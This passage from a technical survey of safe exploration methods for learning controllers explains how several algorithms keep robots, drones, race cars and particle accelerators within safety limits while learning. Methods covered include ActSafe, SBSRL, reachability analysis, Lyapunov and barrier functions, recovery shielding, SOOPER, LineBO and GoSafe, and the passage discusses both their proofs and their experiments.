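Here $\|\sigma\|$ combines the posterior standard deviations of all the state variables into one number. The agent uses the most favourable plausible dynamics for this exploration bonus but the least favourable for the safety test. As with SafeOpt's expanders, the optimism affects only which of the safe policies the agent tries.

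Each episode narrows the intervals and so lowers the worst-case cost of many policies, so more of them meet the safety constraint. After a set number of episodes, ActSafe switches from pure exploration to maximising reward. An agent that seeks reward from the start can get stuck among the policies already known to be safe, as Safe-UCB does among actions.

As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy that ActSafe tries is safe. This requires a seed of policies known to be safe, dynamics with a limited norm, and Gaussian disturbances. The theorem also covers reward. After enough episodes, the agent finds a policy whose expected reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the best that it could reach by expanding the safe set $H$ times. The sufficient number of episodes $n^*$ satisfies

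$$\frac{n^*}{\gamma_{n^*}\,\beta_{n^*}^4} \ge \frac{C\,(H+1)\,T^6}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $T$ is the number of steps per episode and $C$ depends on the problem. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the right-hand side by 64, so the formula is no guide to how long training will take. According to As and colleagues, this was the first proof of both safety and a finite learning time for model-based reinforcement learning with continuous states and actions.

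The algorithm in the theorem is impractical because no computer can search through all plausible functions. The version for Gaussian processes simulates each action sequence several times, drawing each next state at random from the model's prediction, and takes the highest total cost. It also penalizes violations heavily instead of forbidding them.

In the simulated tests, ActSafe explored the dynamics of a pendulum and of a pole on a moving cart for ten episodes, then had to swing each one upright. The pendulum's angular velocity was limited to 6 radians per second, and the cart had to stay near the centre of its track. ActSafe never violated these constraints while learning. A version that relied on the posterior mean did violate them, as did OPAX, an algorithm that explores where its model is uncertain but has no safety rule. However, ActSafe got a lower final reward than either.

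### ActSafe with neural networks

For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks, which copes better with large amounts of data. The disagreement among the networks takes the place of the posterior standard deviation, and the agent estimates a pessimistic cost by adding a penalty at each step:

$$c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|.$$

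If $\lambda$ is large enough, this overestimates the true expected cost. But the researchers tuned $\lambda$ by experiment, which raises the same objection as tuning $\beta$.

An untrained network cannot give useful predictions, so the agent spent the first 200,000 of its 5 million training steps collecting data, and violations during those steps did not count. In simulated navigation tasks, ActSafe then violated the constraints far less than three earlier algorithms, though one of them, LAMBDA, earned slightly more reward. When the researchers gave rewards only near or at the goal, ActSafe clearly outperformed a version without the exploration bonus and exceeded the budget once.

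On a cart-pole task with rare rewards, ActSafe learned the dynamics well enough in a million steps of exploration, while OPAX failed with a million but succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues suggest that the safety constraint helped by keeping ActSafe in a smaller part of the state space, where the rewards were. In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in one simulator and then moved to another with a different motor or more friction. Without the pessimistic penalty and an optimiser designed to stay within constraints, the move was not always safe.

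### Enforcing the limit on every sampled model

Vignola and colleagues object that earlier algorithms prove their guarantees for a worst case that they cannot compute, and then use something else in practice. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws $M$ whole dynamics functions $f^1, \dots, f^M$ and enforces the cost limit on each. In every episode it solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi,\mu) \quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\pi,f^m) \le b - \Delta \;\text{ for every } m, \quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \|\sigma(s_t,a_t)\|\Big] \ge e.$$

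$J_r(\pi,\mu)$ is the expected reward under the posterior mean. The margin $\Delta$ allows for the difference between the real dynamics and the closest sampled function. The algorithm draws the functions before learning starts, and after each episode it clips them to the latest confidence intervals. As the intervals narrow, the samples move closer together and the constraint becomes less restrictive.

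The last condition in SBSRL makes exploration a constraint by requiring a minimum amount of uncertainty, $e$, along the predicted path. With an exploration bonus, designers instead have to choose how much reward information is worth, and a poor choice leads the agent to explore irrelevant states or to stop exploring too early. If the policy with the highest reward already meets the minimum, the condition changes nothing. If no safe policy meets it, the agent has little left to learn from any of them, so it drops the condition and keeps the policy with the highest predicted reward.

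SBSRL's guarantee resembles ActSafe's. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy SBSRL tries is within budget on average, and after finitely many episodes it returns a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best reachable one. A policy is reachable if a continuous series of safe policies leads to it from the policies known to be safe at the start.

### How many samples does the guarantee need?

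The safety proof works if at least one sampled function is within a distance $\zeta$ of the real dynamics for every state and action. Vignola and colleagues adapt a theorem by Prajapat and colleagues to show that this holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\big(1-e^{-d\,(B^2/2+\varphi)}\big)}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of state variables, and $B$ bounds the norm of the prior model's error in each variable. A random function from the prior stays within $\zeta$ of the prior mean everywhere with probability $e^{-\varphi}$, where $\varphi$ depends on $\zeta$. The real function may differ from the prior mean, but the chance of a close match to it is still at least $e^{-B^2/2}$ times that probability. A sample has to match in all $d$ variables, so its chance of success is at least $p = e^{-d(B^2/2+\varphi)}$. All $M$ samples fail to match with probability at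 most $(1-p)^M$, and the formula makes this no larger than $\delta$.

With $B = 1.5$, $\varphi = 2$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the formula requires 103 samples for one state variable, 2,384 for two and about 1.2 million for four.

Even these figures are optimistic, because $\zeta$ has to be tiny. The theorem requires

$$\zeta < \frac{\sigma_w\,\Delta_0}{\sqrt d\;T^2\,C_{\max}},$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the random disturbances, $C_{\max}$ is the highest possible cost per step and $\Delta_0$ is how far the initial safe policy stays below the budget. Take four state variables, episodes of 50 steps, a disturbance of 0.1, and both $C_{\max}$ and $\Delta_0$ equal to 1. Then $\zeta$ must be below 0.00002. With a signal variance of 1, a random function is that close to its mean at even a single point only about once in 60,000 draws, so $\varphi$ is at least 11. The formula then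 requires more than $10^{21}$ samples.

Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes. With $B = 1.5$ and $\varphi = 2$, the theorem then guarantees a 74 per cent probability that at least one sample is close to the real dynamics everywhere for one state variable, but only about 0.01 per cent for the four variables of a cart-pole. A policy can be safe even if no sample is this close, so the low probability does not mean that the agent is almost certain to fail. But the evidence for safety with 30 samples comes from the experiments, not from the theorem.

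### Results in simulation

In five runs each on the pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within budget in every episode and came close to the best possible reward. A version that enforced the budget only on the posterior mean exceeded it on both tasks. On the pendulum, SBSRL learned faster than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration.

However, these main experiments drew each next state separately instead of drawing whole functions, because ActSafe does so and the comparison had to be fair. This method treats errors at successive steps as independent, as moment matching does, and the theorem does not cover it. A separate test compared it with drawing whole functions, either once from the prior or afresh from the posterior before each episode. The choice of method made little difference on the two tasks tested. Final rewards were between −185 and −196 on the pendulum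 and about −275 on the cart-pole. The only violations occurred on the cart-pole when functions were drawn afresh, and they averaged at most 0.03 against a budget of 1.5.

Vignola and colleagues also built a version of SBSRL with an ensemble of five neural networks, which enforces the safety limit on each network's predictions. They trained it on previously collected data before letting it act. They tested it on five simulated tasks, including a racing car, a four-legged robot and a humanoid, with 25 runs per task. SBSRL stayed within the limit in all episodes and earned more reward than SOOPER, a recent safe algorithm. MBPO, a standard algorithm without pessimism, exceeded the limit on some tasks. On the cart-pole, larger ensembles left a wider safety margin but earned slightly less reward.

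### A real race car

The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a target behind a barrier of tyres. The controller chose an action 60 times a second. The car's state has seven variables, but measurements and commands arrived with a delay, so the model also needed recent observations and actions as input. This brought the input to 45 numbers, a size that would be difficult for a Gaussian process.

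The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. The budget of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres but not a serious crash. The researchers first collected 25,000 transitions, about seven minutes of driving, with a safe but mediocre policy. They then let SBSRL learn on the car for 75 episodes and repeated the experiment three times. SBSRL earned more reward than its starting policy and kept the cost within budget throughout. The version that used only the average of the ensemble's cost estimates had higher costs during training.

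The test shows that the idea can work on a fast machine that the agent cannot model exactly. But the test consists of three runs, and the theorem does not apply to neural networks, because nothing ensures that any of the five networks is close to the real dynamics. The agent also depended on initial driving data, and somebody had to supply a safe policy to collect it.

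## How does a learning agent keep a way back to safety?

ActSafe and SBSRL check a whole policy before an episode begins. An agent can also check one action at a time, and may try an action if a known recovery method can return the system to safety from every plausible outcome. The safety proof then has to cover only the recovery method, not the learned policy. SafeMPC does this by ending every plan in a region where a backup policy can take over.

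In the earlier example of the leaning pole, the tilt must not exceed 1.2 degrees, and a push $a$ at a tilt of $x$ leads to a tilt of $1.2x + a$, give or take 0.1. The motor's strongest push is 0.3. At 1.1 degrees the pole is still within its limit, but even the strongest push may leave it at 1.12 degrees, and after four such pushes it may pass 1.2. At 1 degree, the strongest push is just enough to stop the pole from leaning further. The agent can therefore keep the pole between −1 and 1 degree forever.

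That range is an invariant set, meaning that some policy can keep the system inside it indefinitely despite any plausible disturbance. Designers often know only part of the largest invariant set. A state outside the known part is recoverable if a backup policy can bring the system into that part within a fixed number of steps without breaking a constraint. If the designers have certified only the range from −0.4 to 0.4 degrees, a pole at 0.8 degrees is recoverable because repeating the strongest push brings it into that range in at most seven steps.

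### Playing against the worst disturbance

In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, described a way to compute the invariant set while the agent is still learning the dynamics. They write the system's motion as

$$\dot x = h(x) + g(x)\,a + d(x),$$

where the designers know $h$ and $g$, and $d$ is an unknown disturbance that depends on the state, such as air drag.

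Reachability analysis treats safety as a game. The controller tries to keep the system within its constraints, and an imaginary opponent chooses the disturbance, within given limits, to force it out. If $\kappa(x)$ is positive inside the constraints and negative outside, the value of the game is

$$V(x) = \max_{\text{controller}}\;\min_{\text{disturbance}}\;\min_{t \ge 0}\;\kappa(x(t)).$$

$V(x)$ is the smallest safety margin the system will ever have if the controller and the disturbance both play optimally. The states with $V(x) \ge 0$ form the largest invariant set. The agent may take any action while $V(x)$ is positive, but when it reaches zero, the controller overrides the agent with the best action in the game.

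Wider limits on the disturbance leave the agent with a smaller invariant set. If the pole's next tilt could be off by 0.2 instead of 0.1, the set would shrink to 0.5 degrees on each side. If it could be off by only 0.06, the set would cover the full 1.2 degrees. Akametalu and colleagues therefore start with cautious limits and use a Gaussian process to tighten them. They subtract the known part of the motion from the observed motion, fit the Gaussian process to the remainder, and take its mean plus or minus two or three standard deviations as the new limits.

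As before, a surprising measurement does not widen these intervals. Akametalu and colleagues therefore compare each new measurement of the disturbance with the predicted interval. If it falls near the edge of the interval or outside it, the controller takes over and confines the system to states at least as safe as the present one. The system then stays safe if the predicted limits are right along at least one of the many nested boundaries, one for each value of $V$, between the present state and the edge of the original safe set. This is a weaker condition than before.

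*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) tested the approach on a four-rotor drone that had to alternate between heights of 1.5 and 0.1 metres. In the first test, the drone's policy started with every parameter at zero, so the drone fell. The safety controller applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. For a while the controller had to intervene constantly, which slowed learning because the drone could not observe what the policy's overridden commands would have done. After about 40 seconds the learned policy could make the drone climb, and after 60 seconds the drone roughly followed the target heights, without having crashed.

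The fall test used a fixed limit of 1.5 m/s² on the disturbance and no Gaussian process. A second test added the Gaussian process, which gradually enlarged the safe set. A third used a fan to produce wind that was new to the drone. The drone retreated from the disturbed area when it had the live check, but could hit the ground in the same situation without it.

Checking a whole boundary requires the joint probability of the disturbance at many points, and the available numerical methods could handle only about 25. Fisac and colleagues therefore checked only the drone's current state, which is much faster but does not by itself ensure safety over the whole flight. Recomputing the safe set is also slow. *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) used a newer method that cut the average update time in simulations from 2.60 to 0.13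 seconds. Until the update is ready, the drone waits in a smaller, more conservative safe region.

### A quantity that must keep falling

A ball in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom because friction drains its energy. A Lyapunov function $v$ generalises this notion of energy. It is zero at the resting state and positive everywhere else. If every step under a policy $\pi$ lowers $v$ from any non-resting state where $v(x)$ is at most some level $c$, then a system that starts with $v(x) \le c$ stays within that level and eventually comes to rest. All states with $v(x) \le c$ therefore belong to the policy's region of attraction, the set of states from which it brings the system back to rest.

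Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, use a Gaussian process to check this condition when the dynamics are uncertain. They require

$$v(\mu(x,\pi(x))) + L_v\,\beta\,\sigma(x,\pi(x)) < v(x) - L_{\Delta v}\,\tau.$$

The left side is the highest plausible value of $v$ after the next step, where $L_v$ limits how steeply $v$ can change. A computer can only check a grid of states, so the right side includes a margin for the states in between. The margin is a slope limit $L_{\Delta v}$, which depends on the dynamics, the policy and $v$, multiplied by $\tau$, the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point.

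For the pole, let $v$ be the size of the tilt, and let the policy push by $-0.7x$ up to the motor's limit. (The theorem requires a smooth $v$. The squared tilt is smooth, and it falls whenever the size of the tilt does.) With an error of up to 0.1 and a very fine grid, the tilt is certain to fall if it is between 0.2 and 1 degree. A grid with points 0.02 degrees apart needs a margin of 0.03, which lowers the upper end to about 0.85 degrees. Below 0.2 degrees, the model's predictions are too uncertain to show a decrease, so the designers must already know that the policy works there.

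If more data halve the error, a very fine grid certifies tilts from 0.1 to 1.25 degrees. This range goes past the pole's limit of 1.2 degrees because the condition only ensures that the pole returns to rest. Fisac and colleagues criticise the method for leaving out such constraints. The designers would have to cap the region at 1.2 degrees themselves.

The agent may explore with any action that is certain to keep the next state inside the certified region, even if $v$ briefly rises. It picks the state and action where the confidence interval is widest, updates the Gaussian process, improves the policy and looks for the largest level $c$ that passes the test. Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the certified region always lies inside the true region of attraction and exploration never leaves that true region. With enough data, the agent also certifies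 everything it could safely learn about with the given $v$, up to a chosen accuracy.

They tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum with a weak motor, as in the SafeMPC test. The prior model again assumed too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and worked only in a small region around upright. After 50 measurements, a neural-network policy performed far better and had a much larger certified region, which still lay inside the true one. The pendulum never fell during learning. However, they too fixed β at 2, so the theorem does not cover the experiment. The theory also assumes that the agent can reach any state in the region to take a measurement. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) write in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* that the method relies on someone resetting the system at every time step.

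### Correcting each action as little as possible

A barrier function $b$ is positive inside a chosen set of states, zero on its edge and negative outside. The controller may let $b$ fall, but only by a fraction $\eta$ per step. If the learned policy proposes $a_{\text{RL}}$, the controller takes the closest action that obeys this rule:

$$\min_a\;(a - a_{\text{RL}})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad b(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,b(x_t)\;\text{ for every plausible } x_{t+1}.$$

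If $b$ starts positive and $\eta$ is at most 1, $b$ can never become negative. A Gaussian process gives the range of plausible next states. The corrections also guide learning by limiting which policies the agent can explore.

For the pole, take $b(x) = 1 - |x|$ and $\eta = 0.5$. At 0.9 degrees $b$ is 0.1, so after the next step it must be at least 0.05, which means a tilt of at most 0.95. If the learned policy proposes no push, the controller changes this to a push of −0.23. If data reduce the possible error from 0.1 to 0.05, a push of −0.18 is enough, so a better model leads to a smaller correction. A reachability controller, by contrast, does not intervene until the last moment and then takes over completely.

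Choosing $b$ is difficult because the states where $b$ is not negative must form an invariant set, which someone has to find first. For example, $b(x) = 1.2 - |x|$, which uses the real limit of the pole, fails because at 1.2 degrees no push within the motor's range satisfies the rule, so the controller would have no permitted action.

### Recovery-based shielding

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) starts with a small invariant set, which avoids the need to find a large one. At every step, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took the learned policy's proposed action and then followed a backup policy. The agent takes the proposed action if the predicted path stays within the constraints and reaches the invariant set within $N$ steps, with a failure risk of at most $\varepsilon_t$.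 Otherwise, it follows the backup policy.

The shield predicts this path with one Gaussian process per state variable and carries the uncertainty forward by moment matching. Because the backup policy is linear, every mean and variance can be computed in closed form. Around each mean, the shield draws an ellipsoid that extends $z$ standard deviations, where $z$ is about 3.7 for a risk of 1 in 10,000. Every ellipsoid must satisfy the constraints, and the last one must lie inside the invariant set.

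Suppose the pole has a stronger motor, a backup policy that pushes by $-0.7x$, and a certified invariant set from −0.4 to 0.4 degrees. The pole leans by 0.6 degrees, and the learned policy proposes a push of 0.2 in the direction of the lean. With a standard deviation of 0.05 for each prediction, the path looks like this:

| Step | Who acts | Predicted tilt | Standard deviation | Upper end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
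| 1 | learned policy | 0.92 | 0.050 | 1.11 |
| 2 | backup policy | 0.46 | 0.056 | 0.67 |
| 3 | backup policy | 0.23 | 0.057 | 0.44 |
| 4 | backup policy | 0.12 | 0.058 | 0.33 |

The pole stays below 1.2 degrees and is inside the invariant set by the fourth step, so the shield permits the push. A push of 0.4 could take the pole to 1.31 degrees, and the shield would reject it.

If the agent starts in the invariant set and the risks of the individual steps add up to $\sum_t \varepsilon_t = \varepsilon$, the safety theorem guarantees that it stays safe throughout with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. The proof works because the agent always has a verified way back. If the check fails at some step, the agent follows the recovery path from the last successful check. With a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is at least 98 per cent for an episode of 200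 steps and 90 per cent for 1,000 steps. For a task without end, the designers can reduce the permitted risk over time so that the sum stays finite.

A shield could also estimate the risk by simulating many random paths. To confirm with 99 per cent confidence that an action's risk is below 1 in 10,000, it would need to simulate about 46,000 paths for that action without a failure. The closed formula takes the same time to compute at any level of risk.

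### How the shield performed

Goodall and Belardinelli tested the shield on ten simulated tasks, with five runs each. CPO and PPO-Lag are standard algorithms that limit the average cost without using a model. MPS and its extension DMPS are earlier shields that need the exact dynamics, so they ran on easier versions of the tasks, without noise or disturbances. The table gives the reward at the end of training for five of the tasks. All three shields were safe in every final test, and the percentages show how often CPO and PPO-Lag were safe.

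| Task | New shield | MPS | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 (100%) | 188 (91%) |
| Balance it and move the cart | 31 | 43 | 65 | 152 (98%) | 171 (81%) |
| Drive a weak car up a hill | 91 | 85 | 81 | −30 (99.5%) | 73 (88%) |
| Steer around an obstacle | 23 | −2 | 20 | 15 (94%) | 34 (0%) |
| Hopping robot | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,005 (98%) | 624 (0%) |

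Goodall and Belardinelli report that their shield had the highest reward among the fully safe methods on seven of the ten tasks, including two ties. Most of the other five leads were smaller than the standard errors. Matching shields that know the exact dynamics is still a good result, because the new shield has to learn them. In the second row, the unshielded algorithms got about five times as much reward by allowing some failures.

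The figures describe the end of training. The agent violated the constraints early on, when the Gaussian processes were not yet well calibrated. The theorem assumes calibrated models, so its guarantee does not cover the first steps, when the agent has the least data. The algorithm also fills its memory with random experience before it starts to learn. The designers cannot remove the shield after training, because the learned policy was still unsafe without it.

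### What the shield takes for granted

The designers must supply the linear backup policy and its invariant set. In the experiments, Goodall and Belardinelli computed the backup policies from each task's equations or simulator, although the agent was not supposed to know these dynamics. An engineer with a real machine would have to use an approximate model and choose an invariant set that allows for the model's errors.

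On the hopping robot, which has 11 state variables, the invariant set was so small that the shield overrode the learned policy at every step. The robot stayed safe but never used what it had learned. Its reward of 1,000 is what it gets for staying upright for 1,000 steps. The set was also not proven to be invariant, since each candidate was tested only with 256 simulated runs.

Another assumption is that the predicted states follow Gaussian distributions. Goodall and Belardinelli tested this with 5,000 sampled paths per task. The cart-pole states passed at most of the steps reported, but in the obstacle tasks the distributions were measurably lopsided at every step from 12 to 20. With so many samples, a test can detect a harmless deviation, but a risk of 1 in 10,000 depends on the far tails of the distribution, where a small deviation matters most.

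Moment matching also does not account for errors that repeat from step to step, as in the earlier example. If the pole's model made the same error at every step, the standard deviation at the fourth step would be 0.094 instead of 0.058. The chance of missing the invariant set at that step would then be about 0.12 per cent, twelve times the permitted risk. The multiplier $z$ is also right only for crossing one flat boundary at one step. A recovery can fail at any of the $N$ steps and on any side of the safe region, and the check does not add these risks together. The extra risks are often negligible, because most ellipsoids are far from any boundary, but the true probability could be lower than the stated 98 per cent.

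### Starting from a cautious policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* presents SOOPER, which SBSRL outperformed in the simulated tests mentioned earlier. The designers supply a cautious policy, for instance one trained in a simulator or on recorded data, and a budget $b$ for the expected total cost of an episode. SOOPER keeps a way back without an invariant set by letting the cautious policy finish the episode while enough budget remains for it to do so.

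At each step, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic estimate of what is still to come. It may take the action $a_t$ proposed by the learned policy if

$$\sum_{k<t}\gamma^k c_k + \gamma^t\,\bar Q(s_t,a_t) < b.$$

Here $\bar Q$ is the expected cost of taking $a_t$ and then following the cautious policy, plus a penalty wherever the dynamics model is uncertain. Suppose the budget is 10, the episode has cost 4 so far, and there is no discounting. The agent takes the action if $\bar Q$ is 5, since the total of 9 is within budget, but switches to the cautious policy if $\bar Q$ is 7, since the total would be 11.

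The agent trains its policy inside the learned model, where mistakes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the cautious policy would still have earned. It therefore learns to avoid the handover when it can safely earn more. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to gather data that will make later estimates less pessimistic. Unlike ActSafe, it has no separate exploration phase in which it ignores the reward.

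Wendl and colleagues prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The total reward lost over $N$ episodes, compared with the best safe policy, grows no faster than $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt N$, where $\Gamma$ is the information gain after about $N \log N$ observations. For the squared exponential kernel, $\Gamma$ grows slowly enough that the average loss per episode shrinks to zero. For the Matérn kernel $k_{5/2}$ with four inputs, the bound calculated from known limits on $\Gamma$ grows faster than $N$, so it doesn't guarantee that the average loss shrinks.

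The proof makes the usual assumptions of a known norm limit, known slope limits and Gaussian noise. It also requires the cautious policy to stay within the budget under every plausible model and, from every state, to incur no more cost than the best safe policy would. A policy that drives slowly but steers erratically in an unfamiliar corner would not qualify. The guarantee covers only the average total cost, so it does not rule out a single dangerous state. Wendl and colleagues list learning without resets and constraints on particular states as open problems.

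In their experiments, they replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of neural networks. On five simulated tasks, they trained the cautious policies under altered dynamics and then let the algorithms learn under the true ones. SOOPER stayed within budget on all five, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competitor that also stayed within budget. It also stayed within budget on a cart-pole task with camera images, and on a navigation task where the cautious policy was learned from two million recorded transitions.

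SOOPER trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, starting with a cautious policy from a physics simulator. Across five repetitions, it roughly doubled that policy's reward and met the safety constraint throughout training. This is good evidence that an agent can safely improve on a mediocre policy, but the experiment did not test an initial policy that was unsafe on the real car.

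### What the designers must know first

| Method | What the designers supply | What the guarantee concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | Equations for the known part of the motion, first limits on the disturbance | State constraints at all times |
| Lyapunov function | The function, slope limits, a policy that works near rest | Returning to rest |
| Barrier function | A function whose safe region is an invariant set, a rough model | Staying in that region |
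| Recovery-based shielding | A linear backup policy, its invariant set, the size of noise and disturbances | State constraints, once the model is calibrated |
| SOOPER | A cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model | Expected total cost per episode |

The experiments partly support the objection that this prior knowledge provides much of the safety. A fixed model and a fixed limit on the disturbance saved the falling drone, and a backup policy alone saved the hopping robot.

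Fisac and colleagues reply that any guarantee about a system needs some knowledge of how it works, and that every robot designer starts with some. They think using approximate knowledge helps safety, provided the system checks it against new data. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that most models are accurate near the resting state, which is where an initial policy has to work. Goodall and Belardinelli say the benefit is that engineers have to verify only a simple controller, not the learned policy. They accept that finding good backup policies for complex machines is an unsolved problem, and suggest computing them during learning. Wendl and colleagues argue that a prior policy also guides exploration towards promising states, so it helps performance as well as safety.

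These replies are convincing for machines that engineers already understand fairly well. For the pole with the weaker motor, if the designer can limit the error to 0.2, the agent can start with half a degree on each side, and data can extend this to the full 1.2 degrees. But if the lowest limit the designer can set is above 0.25, no invariant set exists, and the agent cannot safely take the measurements that would reduce the error.

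## Where have these methods worked, and how far do they scale?

Safe exploration on real machines is still uncommon. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* reviews 110 papers, published up to 2025, in which Bayesian optimisation tuned a controller directly on hardware. Only 16 used safe exploration, while 57 used the standard method without extensions. Six of the 16 used laboratory demonstrators such as drones and pendulums, five used industrial equipment, and two used walking robots. The vast majority of the 110 tuned fewer than ten parameters.

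### Thirty flights with a drone

Berkenkamp and colleagues tuned two settings of a drone's position controller, which determine how strongly the drone corrects its position and how strongly it damps its speed. On each flight, the drone had five seconds to move one metre. The settings had 10,000 possible combinations, some of which would certainly have crashed the drone. The safe seed was a single combination with which the drone flew stably but badly.

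None of the algorithm's 30 flights with β = 2 fell below the safety limit. The first three tested combinations close to the seed, and later ones were spread over the whole safe set. By the end, the drone moved quickly and smoothly to its target, though Berkenkamp and colleagues show this only as flight paths and don't quantify it. GP-UCB would have begun with the combination whose predicted performance was most uncertain, which makes the drone unstable.

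The limit was a minimum score, meant to exclude settings that made the flight clearly worse than the seed did. The printed formula sets this minimum at 95 per cent of the seed's score. Because the scores are negative, the seed itself would fall below the minimum, so the formula probably contains an error.

In a later experiment, Berkenkamp and colleagues had the drone fly in a circle, with limits of 0.2 metres on its typical tracking error and 0.5 radians per second on its rotation. They treated the drone's speed around the circle as a context, a known quantity that affects the outcome but is not chosen by the algorithm. The kernel measured similarity in speed as well as in settings, so flights at 1 metre per second also gave evidence about slightly higher speeds. This let them safely raise the speed to 1.8 metres per second. At that speed, the best settings for the slow circle would have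 been unsafe, and the new best settings were less aggressive.

### From two settings to forty

SafeOpt checks every action on a grid. With 50 values per setting, the grid has 2,500 points for two settings but about 16 billion for six. A computer that checks a million points per second would need more than four hours to choose one trial with six settings. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues, 2019) describes SafeOpt as difficult to apply with more than three settings.

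The LineBO algorithm repeatedly draws a straight line through the best action found so far and searches only that line. Each line needs only a few hundred grid points, however many settings an action has, and one Gaussian process combines the data from all the lines. If LineBO runs SafeOpt on each line, every trial must still pass SafeOpt's safety test, so the safety guarantee still holds.

LineBO does not keep SafeOpt's guarantee of finding the best reachable action. Suppose the safe set is U-shaped, with the agent at the tip of one arm and the best action at the tip of the other. SafeOpt can expand around the bend, but LineBO can get stuck because no straight line through safe actions connects the tips, and it will not move to the bend if actions there perform worse.

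LineBO's search along random lines can be very slow, even without safety constraints. The error after $K$ lines shrinks roughly like $K^{-2/(d_e-1)}$, where $d_e$ is the number of independent directions in which the function actually varies. Halving the error takes twice as many lines if $d_e$ is 3, 32 times as many if it is 11, and about a million times as many if it is 41. But if the search starts near a good configuration and the function has a single smooth peak there, the number of trials grows only as a power of the number of parameters. LineBO is therefore best at improving a configuration that is already good.

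Particle swarms also avoid the grid. Many candidate actions move through the space towards the most promising ones found so far, and the agent keeps its trials safe by trying only candidates that pass the safety test. However, the swarm can miss an expander, so exploration may stop too early. In simulations by Kirschner and colleagues, LineBO clearly came closer to the optimum than the swarm version of SafeOpt. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) replaces the grid search with local searches from systematically chosen starting points.

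### Tuning particle accelerators

Kirschner and colleagues used LineBO on SwissFEL, a Swiss laser that accelerates electrons to produce X-ray pulses. Operators regularly have to retune its settings to maximize pulse energy. After 600 trials, which took about 15 minutes, LineBO had found settings that gave a higher pulse energy than the operators' previous ones. The safe version also kept the pulse energy above a required minimum. The largest test tuned 40 settings but was run only once.

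The minimum pulse energy protects the experiments that use the X-rays. The main danger to the machine comes from stray electrons, and the monitors that detect them were not available for these tests. Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022), in *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, later repeated the tuning with 16 of these monitors and observed no losses. However, CMA-ES, a standard search method without a safety rule, reached a similar pulse energy, so the test provides little evidence about whether the safety rule was needed.

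A proton accelerator at the same institute was a harder test. It shuts down its beam when any of many loss and temperature signals passes a limit. The researchers gave the algorithm 224 of these limits, using the lower warning level wherever a signal had one. They also restricted each change to about a tenth of a setting's range. The machine's control systems settle faster after small changes, so runs without this restriction took about one and a half times as long.

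When tuning five magnets with a weak beam, all the safe variants reduced the losses without causing a shutdown. A version without the safety test caused a shutdown at trial 19, and Nelder–Mead, another standard search method, caused one at trial 12.

At full intensity, with 16 magnets, a variant that moved along the direction of steepest predicted improvement completed two runs without a shutdown, but one that adjusted a single magnet at a time caused a shutdown and ended after 110 trials. Both variants used one Gaussian process for the highest of the 224 signals, with no safety margin. The highest signal has a kink wherever one signal overtakes another, so it is less smooth than the kernel assumes. Kirschner and colleagues think either these kinks or noise near a limit caused the shutdown. Their earlier weak-beam test used more cautious settings, including a safety margin of 10 per cent.

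### Crossing to a separate safe region

The methods described so far search only the safe region that contains the seed. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) can search outside that region on machines where a controller can step in during a trial. For example, a pendulum takes time to fall, so another controller may be able to catch it. SafeOpt doesn't allow for this because it treats a trial as a single event that is either safe or unsafe.

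GoSafe first runs SafeOpt from the seed. It then starts trials from different states to learn which starting states are safe for each certified setting. Finally, it tries uncertified settings, including ones far from the seed. If the machine reaches the edge of the states from which it can recover, GoSafe switches to a certified setting that is safe from there. If a trial ends without a switch, the new setting is safe, and SafeOpt can explore the region around it.

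Baumann and colleagues prove that GoSafe is as safe as SafeOpt, under similar assumptions. They also prove that GoSafe finds the best setting overall if that setting keeps the machine within the states from which GoSafe can learn to recover. A good setting that briefly swings the machine outside those states would trigger the backup every time, so GoSafe would never accept it. The proof also assumes continuous monitoring, but the experiment measured the state only 50 times per second, so the backup had to take over early.

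The test machine was a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a rotating arm. GoSafe tuned two settings with β = 3. It spent 20 trials near the seed and 100 learning where it could recover, then searched more widely. The backup interrupted most of the later trials, but GoSafe found a second safe region with slightly better settings. The pole did not fall in any run.

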